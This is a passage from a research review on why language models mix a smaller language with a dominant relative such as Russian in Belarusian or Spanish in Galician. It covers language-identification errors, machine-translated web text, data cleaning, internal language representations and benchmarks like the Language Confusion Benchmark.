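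Fedorova and colleagues added Serbian in Latin letters to a new version of OpenLID, but it still makes many mistakes. When they tested it on 2,600 sentences from parliamentary debates, 153 of them from Bosnia, fewer than 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian came from the Bosnian parliament. About a fifth of the mistakes they examined were unavoidable because the sentences contained nothing to tell the languages apart.

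A neighbour's language can enter the training data even when it belongs to a different language family. Yiddish is a Germanic language written mostly in Hebrew letters, and Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found in *MameLoshnLM* that 21.9% of the pages labelled Yiddish in mC4, a widely used web collection, were in Hebrew.

Published accuracy figures tend to understate these problems, because the usual test sentences are clean. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), speakers labelled lines from real web pages in 109 languages. GlotLID's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of each language's texts it finds, was 68.6 out of 100 on these lines and 96.5 on a standard test of professionally translated sentences. The two tests cover different languages, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Many of the errors also don't involve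 neighbouring languages. For example, GlotLID labelled a line of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo.

### A small error rate and a large neighbour

Even a very accurate language identification program can add a lot of the neighbour's text to a small corpus. Suppose the smaller language has 1 million pages and the program labels all of them correctly. If the neighbour has 100 million pages and the program mislabels 0.5% of them as the smaller language, 500,000 of the neighbour's pages enter the corpus. A third of the resulting 1.5 million pages are then in the wrong language.

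In general, if the neighbour has *r* times as many pages and the program mislabels a share *e* of them, the neighbour's share of the corpus is

*re* / (1 + *re*)

Russian has 500 times as many pages as Belarusian, so if the program mislabelled Russian pages as Belarusian at the same 0.5% rate, 71% of the "Belarusian" corpus would be Russian. To keep the Russian share below 5%, the program could mislabel only about one Russian page in 10,000.

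Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) show the effect in *GlotLID* with Tibetan and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. On a test with the same number of sentences in each language, GlotLID labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, and the resulting Dzongkha corpus was 91% clean. They then counted every Tibetan sentence 100 times to imitate a larger neighbour. The 103 errors became 10,300, and the corpus was 9% clean, although the program had not changed.

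Some pairs do much better than the 0.5% in the example. The collection of Oepen and colleagues has about 4 million Galician documents and 725 million Spanish ones. If 3% of the Galician documents were in the wrong language, the top of the speakers' range, and all of those were Spanish, that would be 120,000 documents, or one in every 6,000 Spanish ones. (Other filters also removed documents from the collection, so the program alone may make more mistakes.)

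The effect of a mislabelled page depends on how developers use the label. A model normally doesn't see the label in pretraining, so a Spanish page filed under Asturian teaches it Spanish, much as it would under the correct label, and adds little to the hundreds of millions of Spanish pages already there. The harm probably comes when developers repeat the smaller language's pages to give them more weight, or continue pretraining on an "Asturian" corpus that is a quarter Spanish. They then make the model more likely to produce Spanish while believing they are teaching it Asturian.

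### Mixed writing

When forms from a neighbouring language appear in a genuine Belarusian page, the model can learn that they belong there because the surrounding text is Belarusian. Sorting whole documents by language does not remove them. When Oepen and colleagues labelled the individual segments of their documents, an average of only 71.5% received the same language label as the document. This share tends to be lower for languages with little text and for those easily confused with a larger relative. Some of the mismatches must be errors, since short lines are hard to label, and others may be menus or quotations in another language.

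Speakers also switch languages as they write. Kargaran and colleagues point out that this mixes languages in the data used to train the identification software itself. Gilyak is spoken in Russia's Far East, where Russian dominates, and GlotLID's Gilyak examples most likely contain many sentences that are partly or wholly Russian. A program trained on them learns to treat Russian words as a sign of Gilyak, so it may let more Russian into the text collected for Gilyak.

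A page that gives a Ukrainian dish its Russian name, for example, does not show whether the author was joking, quoting a menu or simply used to the Russian word. Russian can also influence a text that contains no Russian words. Pilinka and colleagues suspect that the share of Belarusian speakers who were raised in Russian has grown since a 2013 study of these speakers. Such a speaker could write a sentence that follows a Russian pattern but uses only Belarusian words, and a language identification program would correctly label it Belarusian.

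### Machine-translated pages

Much of the web in smaller languages is uncorrected machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched sentences with the same meaning across 90 languages, using web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. On average, a translated sentence in one of the ten largest languages appeared in four languages, while one in the ten smallest appeared in 8.6. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on an automatic quality measure, which suggests that programs had produced them in bulk.

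This text seems to come mostly from English rather than from a neighbouring language. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the most widely translated sentences from one common category and traced most of them to low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, apparently written in English to earn advertising money. They caution that the finding may not hold for other topics. The Yiddish audit also suggests an English origin. Katz and colleagues judged at least 29.8% of the pages to be machine-translated, mainly because their web addresses showed that they belonged to sites with many automatic language versions. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources.

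Translation can bring in the neighbour's forms, most clearly when the source text is in the neighbour's language. Belazar, for example, brought artificial forms into the Belarusian press by translating from Russian. A program that translates from English can have a similar effect if it learned Belarusian alongside a great deal of Russian, because it may use a Russian word where it lacks a Belarusian one. The resulting text then contains Russian words even though its topic and phrasing come from English.

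Wikipedia matters more to small languages than to large ones. In an earlier release of the collection that Oepen and colleagues describe, more than 20 languages drew at least a quarter of their documents from it. Removing near-duplicates across all their crawls cut this to seven languages. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, who manages the Greenlandic edition, began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates do not show how many were translated from a neighbour's language rather than from English. GlotLID and OpenLID, which sort text by language, are also trained partly on Wikipedia, so they may learn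 to recognise a language from bad articles.

Developers also add machine-written text to the training data themselves. Oepen and colleagues, for instance, are translating English documents to create more training material for languages with little text. As a hypothetical example, if the translating model used a Russian word in place of a Belarusian one once in every hundred words, a billion words of its output would contain 10 million such errors, all in otherwise fluent Belarusian. The next model would learn them as normal usage, though only an experiment could show how far later models would reproduce them.

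The direction of translation affects which language contains the model's mistakes. To get more examples for training their English-to-Belarusian system, Pilinka and colleagues had a language model translate 2,300 passages of informal Belarusian from the web into English, twice each. The model's mistakes ended up in the English, while the system learned its Belarusian from the original web text.

### Cleaning Belarusian text with ReMova

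ReMova, a procedure that Pilinka and colleagues built to clean pairs of English and Belarusian texts, deals with several of these problems. In their view, interference from Russian, Ukrainian and Polish can affect vocabulary, pronunciation-based spelling, word forms, sentence structure and style.

The procedure first drops translation pairs that are only one or two words long and repairs damaged characters. Wikificator, a set of replacement rules maintained by Belarusian Wikipedia editors, corrects common misspellings and converts forms of Taraškievica, the alternative standard. GlotLID identifies the language and assigns a confidence score, and LanguageTool, a spellchecker, counts the problems on the Belarusian side. A filter then removes near-duplicates, pairs with too many problems, and pairs whose language or length looks wrong. Finally, BLASER scores how closely the two sides match in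 meaning, with a lower threshold for film subtitles because they often shorten what was said.

Pilinka and colleagues started with 8,980 sentence pairs from Tatoeba, a collection of sentences translated by volunteers. They dropped 1,081 for being too short, 692 for spelling problems, 231 as duplicates, 23 for language or length and 204 for poor translation, which left 6,749. The language check removed at most 23 pairs, so the spellchecker or the Wikificator rules must have removed most of any Russian influence that the procedure caught. A spellchecker can catch a Russian word that is not in its Belarusian dictionary, but it will pass *dyvan* used to mean a sofa, because the word is correctly spelled.

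In their matched comparison of cleaned and uncleaned training text, Pilinka and colleagues scored translations of 854 sentences, mainly with BLEU. BLEU finds the share of the output's single words that also occur in the human translation, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for these shares,

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^¼

where *b* is 1 unless the output is too short, in which case it is lower. A wrong word in the middle of a sentence spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four.

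They also used COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

| Model | Measure | Before further training | Uncleaned text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | BLEU | 24.98 | 28.25 | 32.63 |
| Gemma 4 | BLEU | 25.23 | 27.78 | 31.40 |
| NLLB | BLEU | 27.24 | 29.23 | 31.22 |
| TranslateGemma | COMET | 89.63 | 87.33 | 90.03 |
| Gemma 4 | COMET | 84.80 | 86.99 | 88.85 |
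| NLLB | COMET | 86.67 | 87.90 | 89.12 |

Every model scored higher on both BLEU and COMET when trained on cleaned rather than uncleaned text, and the difference in BLEU was about twice as large for the two Gemma models as for NLLB. Training on uncleaned text lowered TranslateGemma's COMET score, and training on cleaned text raised it by only 0.4 points, so by this measure cleaning mostly prevented damage. Gemma 4's BLEU score on conversational sentences also fell with uncleaned text, from 32.54 to 31.61, but rose to 34.74 with cleaned text.

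The filters removed much else besides Russian influence, so the gain cannot be attributed to removing that influence alone. The test also favours the procedure because its human translations follow the same official standard that the filter enforces. A model that had merely stopped writing *plian* for *plan* would therefore score higher. Pilinka and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant or have people judge the translations, and nobody has checked how well COMET works for Belarusian. They could better isolate the effect of Russian by having readers sort the rejected sentences by type of problem and then training a model with only the Russian-influenced ones put back.

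### The objection that cleaning is purism

A filter depends on a norm for correct usage, and critics can reasonably ask who chose it. Sviatlana Liasovich, whom Pilinka and colleagues cite as an opposing voice, argued in 2024 that online media show how the vocabulary of living Belarusian is changing. If she is right, a filter that removes words because they look Russian, or because a translation program introduced them, may remove words that people now use.

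Pilinka and colleagues reply that they do not want to decide how Belarusian should develop. Their procedure standardises spelling, vocabulary and typography, but accepts new word forms and leaves sentence structure alone. This answers only part of the objection. Accepting new words depends on the spellchecker's dictionary, and they reviewed only the words it flagged most often, so a rare new word still counts against a sentence. The procedure also deliberately removes Taraškievica, though they are open about covering only the official standard and say that other varieties need their own data and tests. Leaving sentence structure alone also means that Russian constructions stay in the text. They mention syntax as future work, and a filter for it would raise the same objection.

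Sorting by language can unintentionally have a similar effect. Older Croatian speakers still use words from the time when Serbo-Croatian was treated as one language. Fedorova and colleagues examined 50 Croatian parliamentary sentences that the software had labelled Bosnian and attributed 36% of the errors to such words. A stricter sorter may discard even more of a smaller language. In a test on regional languages of Italy, requiring OpenLID and GlotLID to agree reduced false labels but also removed 45% of the Venetian texts. Fedorova and colleagues warn that demand for models that write correct standard language may lead to the loss of text in smaller varieties, along with the cultural knowledge it holds.

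Katz and colleagues avoided some of this by choosing trusted sources instead of filtering out individual words. Their Yiddish corpus of 915 million words comes from nine such sources, mainly about 12,000 digitised books, and includes internet forums where people write less standard Yiddish. Such a corpus keeps whatever German, Hebrew or Slavic elements Yiddish authors use. This approach is not possible for a language that lacks a large printed literature or the means to digitise it.

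## How a trained model comes to choose the neighbour's form

A model trained on flawless Belarusian and flawless Russian still chooses between them at each word and can choose the wrong one, so cleaning the training text does not solve the whole problem. The process can be divided into four steps: the languages share tokens and internal representations, the model estimates which language it is writing, it scores candidate words from both languages, and the software picks one. The evidence for these steps comes from different kinds of model, and little of it concerns a smaller language beside a dominant neighbour.

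### From shared tokens to a word

Galician and Spanish probably share very common tokens such as *de*, *que* and *se*, and tokens this frequent seem to matter most in connecting two languages. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment with two artificial copies of English, which had separate tokens except where the researchers merged them. Merging only the most frequent 2% of tokens gave a score of 59.9% for generalising from one copy to the other, and merging 64% gave 89.0%. Real languages differ in more than their tokens, and the same study found that partial overlap between them helps less than a complete merger.

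The model then passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the activations, a long list of numbers for each token. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) cites research suggesting that the middle layers do much of their processing in a representation space common to all languages, while the first and last layers keep some structure specific to each language. A middle layer might represent something like "feminine indefinite article", which the last layers turn into Galician *unha* or Portuguese *uma*.

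The activations also encode the language of the text, and a simple classifier can read it off. This information is the model's language estimate, and it need not sit in a separate component like the control system in Green's account of bilinguals. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025), classifiers trained on the last layers of two small models did worse at telling English from Spanish than at other pairs. The study attributes this to the relatedness of the two languages, and Galician and Spanish are much more closely related.

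In a simplified picture, the probability of the next word is an average over the possible languages, weighted by the estimate:

*p*(word) = *p*(Galician) × *p*(word | Galician) + *p*(Spanish) × *p*(word | Spanish)

Finally, the software that runs the model either takes the most probable candidate or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If *unha* has 60% and *uma* 40%, taking the most probable candidate always gives *unha*, while drawing at random gives *uma* two times out of five. (A filter can also block candidates at this point.)

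### A toy calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented, and real models probably don't follow such a simple rule. Suppose that before any text appears, the odds are 100 to 1 that it will be in the neighbour's language. That is about the ratio of Spanish to Galician in the *MrBERT* training mix. Each word that only the smaller language uses shifts the odds tenfold towards that language, and words that both languages use don't change the odds. After *k* distinctive words, the odds for the neighbour are 100 / 10*ᵏ*.

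| Distinctive words so far | Odds, neighbour to smaller language | Probability of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

Two distinctive words give even odds, and three give odds of 10 to 1 for the smaller language. Almost every Estonian word is distinctive next to Russian, so three words of text are enough to reach 10 to 1. If only one Galician word in five is distinctive next to Spanish, it takes about fifteen. A short request is therefore easier to misidentify when its language has a close relative.

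The model's own output also counts as evidence of which language the text is in. If the odds are 10 to 1 for Galician, a single word that only Spanish uses brings them back to even, which makes another Spanish word more likely. Words from the neighbour language should therefore appear in clusters, and sometimes a whole passage should switch to that language. The long Portuguese stretches in ChatGPT's Galician dictionary entries fit this pattern, though they could have other explanations.

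An accurate language estimate does not always prevent an intrusion, because the model may have learned the right word poorly. Suppose the model estimates 91% Galician and 9% Spanish, and the next word is rare. If the language is Galician, the model gives the correct word a probability of 5% and spreads the rest over many other words. If it is Spanish, the model gives the Spanish word 90%. Overall, the correct Galician word gets 0.91 × 0.05, or about 4.5%, and the Spanish word gets 0.09 × 0.90, or about 8%. Even software that always takes the most probable word would therefore choose the Spanish one.

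Small chances also add up over a text. If each word has a 1% chance of being the neighbour's, the chance of at least one intruding word in a 300-word answer is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and the average is three. To bring the chance for the whole answer below 5%, the chance per word would have to fall to about 1 in 5,800. This assumes that the words are independent. If intrusions cluster, the same average comes from fewer answers with more intruding words in each.

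Under the tenfold rule, the chance of choosing the neighbour's form for any given word would soon fall far below 1%, since every further distinctive word strengthens the estimate. If a model keeps inserting Russian words deep into a long Belarusian text, another cause is probably involved, such as gaps in its vocabulary or training text that was mixed or mislabelled.

### Editing the language estimate in speech models

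The clearest causal evidence that a model's estimate of the language changes its output comes from speech models. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) studied two programs that turn recordings into phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish words, such as the *p* and *b* in "pat" and "bat". For any two languages, they compared how often a program kept the sounds that both languages have with how often it kept the sounds that only one has. A general drop in accuracy would affect both groups. If the program applies one language's sound system to the other, the losses should fall mainly on sounds that the first language lacks.

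Yanuka and colleagues first used recordings in 43 languages that were in neither program's training data. A classifier used the programs' activations to assign each language to the most similar of 16 known languages. For one program, it assigned Teop, a language of Papua New Guinea, to Thai. Within each language, the researchers compared the third of recordings assigned most confidently with the third assigned least confidently. In the most confident third, the programs kept fewer of the sounds that the assigned language lacks, by 5.3 percentage points in one program and 6.0 in the other. They kept slightly more of the sounds that the two languages share, so bad recordings are an unlikely explanation. The evidence is still only correlational, and the correlation is fairly small.

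The causal test used recordings in the 16 known languages. The researchers averaged the activations for each language and found the 15 directions along which these averages differ, which make up less than 2% of the dimensions in each model. They then took a recording in one language, replaced its position along those directions with another language's average, and left everything else unchanged. The models lost 86–88% of the sounds that they had previously got right but that the new language lacks. The drop for sounds that both languages have was only a quarter to a third as large. A third model, which generates speech from phonemes, lost about half of the sounds that the new language lacks.

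The controls make this more convincing. Changing random directions by the same amount caused a drop of 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with 35 to 78 for the language directions. Editing towards the new language also introduced sounds that only that language uses, while editing towards a different language introduced almost none of them.

A control that set every recording to the average of all 16 languages, removing the language information without favouring any one language, caused about half of the loss in the two recognition programs and two thirds in the speech generator. A large part of the damage therefore came from losing the right language rather than from being shifted towards a particular wrong one.

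Yanuka and colleagues also tried the reverse on recordings that switch between two languages. They replaced the estimate based on the whole recording with one based on about two seconds around each sound. For the speech generator, they based the estimate on a short stretch of text instead. These changes removed between 34% and 69% of the interference. They did not edit the estimate for any of the 43 unseen languages, so the causal claim about those languages rests on the similarity between the two sets of results.

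### What carries over to text

Text models have comparable directions. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), edits along a few directions reliably changed the output language in seven models from four families. When English was one of the two languages, the models tended more strongly towards English, and very strong edits in later layers often produced broken text.

Arabic is the closest test case for a dominant related language. Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written standard, has far more text than the spoken dialects, which share much of its vocabulary and grammar. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences with the same meaning in a dialect and in Standard Arabic, and averaged the differences between the model's activations for each pair. Adding this average difference to the activations while the model was writing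 moved its output towards the dialect, even when the request was in Standard Arabic.

Of the two models, ALLaM kept to the dialect after only 10 to 20 steered tokens. The toy calculation predicts this, because the dialect words already written count as evidence that more will follow. Fanar slipped out of the dialect unless the steering continued, so the prediction does not always hold.

Elozeiri and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to particular dialects, and found them mostly in the last layers. Amplifying these neurons strengthened some dialects when the request was already in dialect, but did not make the model answer in dialect when the request was in Standard Arabic. The neurons accounted for only 5–21% of the dialect direction. Information about a close variety seems to be spread widely through the model, which would make interference hard to correct by changing a few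 parts.

A model may favour the dominant variety in its output even if that variety does not dominate its internal processing. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) compared activations for the same travel phrases in 25 city dialects and Standard Arabic. If a model processed dialects by way of Standard Arabic, their activations should lean towards it. They did not, and each of the 26 varieties attracted close to the one twenty-sixth share expected by chance. The varieties did overlap heavily, and in about 30% of comparisons a token's activation fitted a competing variety better than its own.

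The bias towards Standard Arabic must then arise elsewhere. Sallouh and colleagues suggest its share of the training data, its more regular spelling or preferences learned in post-training, but did not test these explanations. They call their findings exploratory because they had at most 400 sentences per variety. Their result is consistent with the idea that close varieties overlap inside the model and that frequency decides which form it produces.

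Other parts of the speech evidence do not apply to text generation. A recording determines which sound is correct, but a model writing a new Belarusian sentence has no recording to follow. The recognition programs use what comes before and after a sound, while a text generator has only the earlier text. A language also has only a few dozen phonemes and lacks some of its neighbour's, but it has tens of thousands of words and shares many of them with its neighbour. Finally, the edits completely replaced one language estimate with another, so they do not show that a slightly wrong estimate puts a single Russian word into a Belarusian sentence.

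### Where text models switch language

When a model slips into another language, one token can determine the language of what follows. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-8B, a model trained mainly on English, with requests in 15 languages. On average, only 36.5% of its answers were in the right language in every line. The researchers then replaced the first token in the wrong language with the one that a version of the model with multilingual post-training would have written. This raised the average to 68.9%, and the figure for Russian from 28.0% to 78.6%. Replacing one token closed only part of the gap to the multilingual version, which averaged 96.8%.

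To see what happens before a model switches language, researchers applied TunedLens, a tool that converts the activations in any layer into a list of likely next tokens, to Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the lists in the early and middle layers, even when the answer came out in the right language. The requested language overtook English in the last few layers in successful cases, but not in unsuccessful ones.

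The researchers also tried to find the neurons responsible. They looked for neurons that mattered much more at switch points in the original model than in the multilingual version, and set the activations of the top 100 to zero. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages, with little change on two other language tasks. Zeroing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect, but zeroing the 100 with the highest total importance, a method that doesn't require the multilingual version, raised the share to 67.1%.

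Most of these slips were into English, also the language of the intermediate guesses. A Galician answer that slips into Portuguese may go wrong in the same late layers, but Nie and colleagues did not test closely related pairs. Their measure also labels whole lines, so a Galician line with one Portuguese word would probably be labelled Galician.

### Strong associations

A word that a model has learned to expect can also interfere when the context calls for a different one. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and reading the word interferes with naming the ink. Wang (2026) built a similar test for language models in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. In the prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model is asked for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", but the familiar association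 is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class".

In one small Gemma model, the odds of "forest" over "hospital" were about 6,300 times lower with "doctor" than with "class". The odds still favoured "forest" by about 3,000 to 1, so a test that only counted right answers would have missed the effect. All 11 models showed interference, and on average it cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of 4 to 15.

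Wang then measured how strongly each model preferred the familiar word when the prompt contained no new definition. After adjustments for word frequency, model size and other factors, a tenfold stronger preference was associated with about 30% more interference. This held for three of the four kinds of item, including words with several meanings and technical terms, but not for antonyms, such as "small" redefined as "big".

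In a second experiment, Wang copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt in five small models, using only antonym items. This restored nearly all of the right answer's lead when the activations came from the same item. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, the familiar word's score still fell, but the right answer's score fell further, so weakening the wrong word was not enough to repair the error.

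The study used only English words, so it does not test interference from neighbour languages. By analogy, it suggests two predictions that would be easy to test. Common Russian words should intrude on Belarusian more than rare ones do, and suppressing Russian words should help little if the model knows the Belarusian ones poorly.

### Whether closeness causes harm

In the toy calculation, a close neighbour poses a greater risk because shared words do not help tell the languages apart. Results from experiments on negative interference are less consistent.

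*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compares small models trained on one language alone with small models trained on that language and English. Of six languages, only Swahili did better with English. On a test of finding names in text, the score for Telugu, which had just 300,000 sentences, fell from 82.1 to 76.2. Until then, researchers had mostly reported such losses for large languages.

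Pairing a language with a more distant one seemed to lower its score further. On the same test, English scored 78.6 when paired with French and 75.8 when paired with Russian, though Russian also differs from French in script. Hindi and Telugu scored about the same whether or not the model also learned a close relative, Marathi or Kannada. The relatives did help when the model learned the task from English examples and then had to perform it in Hindi or Telugu.

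Two years later, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, argued that closeness matters little. They measured interference as a relative change in loss:

(*L*alone − *L*together) / *L*alone

Researchers trained models to translate from English into Estonian and one other language, either Finnish, French, Russian or Chinese. With only 118,000 Estonian sentence pairs, adding Finnish, which is related to Estonian, seemed to help. With all 2.2 million pairs, the advantage shrank, except in very small models. A similar experiment with Spanish gave much the same result.

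Model size and the amounts of text mattered far more. When Spanish made up a fifth of 75 million sentence pairs, it suffered badly in models with 11 and 44 million parameters, not at all in one with 176 million, and benefited in one with 705 million. This suggests that much of the apparent conflict between languages arises because the model is too small. Current large models are far bigger, but they also have far more text to fit.

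The largest comparison is *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues, 2025), which covers 83 languages, including Belarusian and Galician. It trained a separate tiny two-layer model on each language and on each of the 3,403 possible pairs, using a million sentences per language, and measured interference with the same formula as Shaham and colleagues. Adding a second language did harm in every case except one, Bosnian trained with Croatian. Those two languages are so similar that the Croatian text probably worked almost like more Bosnian text.

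Languages from the same family interfered with each other no less than unrelated languages did, and similarity between the representations of translated sentences did not predict the damage either. A shared script was a better predictor, as languages written in the same script tended to harm each other less. The damage was also asymmetrical. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to other languages but suffered a good deal itself.

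Alastruey and colleagues gave every language the same number of sentences, which removed the imbalance that makes a neighbour dominant. Two-layer models also have little capacity to share anything between languages. In larger models, languages marked as harmful in the matrix lowered scores more than those marked as harmless, but the researchers tested only a few languages.

The greater difficulty is that all three studies measure how much performance drops, not how often the model borrows forms. Suppose a model gives the correct Galician word a probability of 60%. The remaining 40% might all go to the Spanish word or be spread over a thousand unrelated words. The model's loss on that word is −log 0.6, about 0.51, in both cases. A close neighbour such as Spanish could therefore leave the loss unchanged, or even lower it, while making most of the remaining errors Spanish words.

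The same problem affects the best recent test of shared vocabulary. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 models, each on English and one of six other languages, changing only which tokens the two languages shared. They then taught each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. With no shared tokens, accuracy in Spanish was 42.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. It was 74.6% with all the usual shared tokens, and the same with only the half whose meanings were least similar across the two languages. In Arabic, accuracy was lower with the tokens whose meanings were dissimilar (49.4%) than with those whose meanings were similar (61.1%).

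However, sharing a token did make the models represent its meanings more similarly. When a pair of languages such as English and Turkish shared only the tokens with dissimilar meanings, the models represented those tokens more alike across the two languages than separate tokens that meant the same thing. This did no visible harm in the tests, but the models only had to choose a label or find an answer in a given passage, and never had to choose between an English word and a Turkish one.

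Sharing representations with a dominant neighbour may help a model understand a smaller language but make its writing in that language worse. Sallouh and colleagues cite an experiment by Elshabrawy and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to keep its representations of Arabic dialects apart from those of Standard Arabic and found that it then wrote better dialect.

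## The neighbour's words, spelling and grammar in generated text

A model can write a whole answer in the wrong language or insert single words from a neighbour's language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 answering a Japanese request for an article on rowing exercise in English. In *From Bytes to Borsch*, Kiulian, Polishko and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma 7B further on Ukrainian instructions. The model then produced a Ukrainian weather forecast with the Russian words *budet, no mestami* ("will be, but in places") instead of the Ukrainian *bude, ale mistsiamy*.

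The neighbour's grammar can also appear in words that are otherwise correct. The same model wrote *olivtsov* for "of pencils" instead of the correct *olivtsiv*, putting the Russian ending *-ov* on a Ukrainian stem. A search for Russian words would not find this error, because the Russian word for pencils is *karandashi*.

Language identification software can easily catch the English article about rowing. A Ukrainian spellchecker can catch *budet* and *olivtsov*, though it won't link either to Russian. A Galician sentence made of correct Galician words in a Spanish order would get past both language identification software and a Galician spellchecker.

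### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere, the company that makes the Command models, created the Language Confusion Benchmark, which became the usual reference for this kind of test. It covers 15 large languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same one. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for an answer in one of the other 14 languages. The models write at most 100 tokens per answer.

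The first measure is the line-level pass rate. A program splits each answer at the line breaks and runs fastText, a language identification tool, on every line of more than four words. One line in the wrong language fails the whole answer. The second measure, the word-level pass rate, looks for wrong words only in the answers that passed the first check:

line-level pass rate = answers with no wrong line / all answers

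word-level pass rate = answers with no wrong line and no wrong word / answers with no wrong line

If 10 of 100 answers contain a line in the wrong language and 9 of the other 90 contain a word in the wrong language, the line-level and word-level pass rates are both 90%, and 81 answers are clean. The word-level rate means little without the line-level rate. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one in faultless Arabic has a word-level rate of 100%. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which would be about 2% for this model.

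| Model | Same language, % of answers with no wrong line | English request for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 came out a few months apart in 2024. By the end of that year, the better models hardly ever replied in the wrong language when asked an ordinary question in a large language. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest for those languages, but its design still influences how researchers measure the problem.

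All eight models that average above 98% on same-language requests score lowest in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and many sentences are correct in both. The models may have written some lines in Malay, but it seems at least as likely that fastText labelled some correct Indonesian lines as Malay.

A small experiment in the same study supports the idea that intrusions happen where a model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. Command R answered 15 Chinese prompts, and English intruded in five of the answers, at nine of about 1,500 token positions. The software drew each token at random from the most probable candidates, and it kept an average of 3.6 candidates where English intruded and 1.6 elsewhere. Nine intrusions is a very small sample, and all of them were English in Chinese text.

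### What the word check leaves out

For the six languages in the benchmark that don't use the Latin alphabet, the word check looks only for English words. For the others, it looks for characters from another script, such as a Chinese character in a Spanish word. Marchisio and colleagues chose these narrow rules to limit false alarms. No standard tool reliably identified the language of single words, and they cite a 2023 study in which language models scored only 79 to 86 out of 100 at finding the language switches in mixed text. A single word also often belongs to more than one language. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), a study of speech systems, points out that *ja* is a word in more than ten languages, and suggests that looking for an unexpected script can be more practical than looking for an unexpected language.

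This makes the word-level pass rate useless for detecting words from most neighbour languages. A Galician answer full of Spanish, Portuguese or English words would pass, because all four languages use the Latin alphabet. A Belarusian answer full of Russian words would also pass, because the rule for Cyrillic covers only English words. A score of 100% for Galician would show little more than that the model had not inserted Chinese or Arabic characters.

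A newer detector has the same gap. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to stay in one language, marks a word as an error if it contains a character from outside the expected language's script, and puts the chance of missing an error at "practically zero". That may be right for English words in Korean text, but the detector would miss practically all Spanish words in Galician, German words in Luxembourgish, and Bokmål forms in Nynorsk, the less used of Norway's two written standards, because each pair shares a script. It would have similar trouble telling Mandarin from Cantonese, which share most of their characters, and Standard Arabic from the Arabic dialects, which use the same script.

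Checking letters instead of scripts helps a little, because Belarusian does not use the Russian letters и, щ or ъ, and Ukrainian does not use ы, э, ё or ъ. But in the five mixed sentences from Gemma that Kiulian and colleagues print, the word for "coloured", whose Russian ending has an ы, is the only one with a letter that Ukrainian lacks. *Budet*, *mestami* and *olivtsov* use only Ukrainian letters.

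The line-level check usually misses a single Spanish word in a Galician line, because one word rarely changes the line's label. It may also label a correct Galician line "Portuguese", as GlotLID did with most of the shared sentences that Tichý and Libovický collected. *AfroScope* (2026), a study of language identification for African languages, found that the software confused the same related or geographically close languages in at least four of its six test sets.

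An all-or-nothing score makes these false alarms more costly. Suppose the software mislabels 2% of correct Galician lines and each answer has ten lines. The chance that a flawless answer fails is then

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A model with perfect Galician would score about 82%, and one that used a Spanish word in every line could score the same.

### Language Confusion Entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, wanted a measure that takes account of how much of an answer is in the wrong language and how many languages are involved. They label every line or every word with a language and work out each language's share, *p*. They then compute

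*H* = −Σ (1 − *p*) log *p* − Σ *p* log *p*

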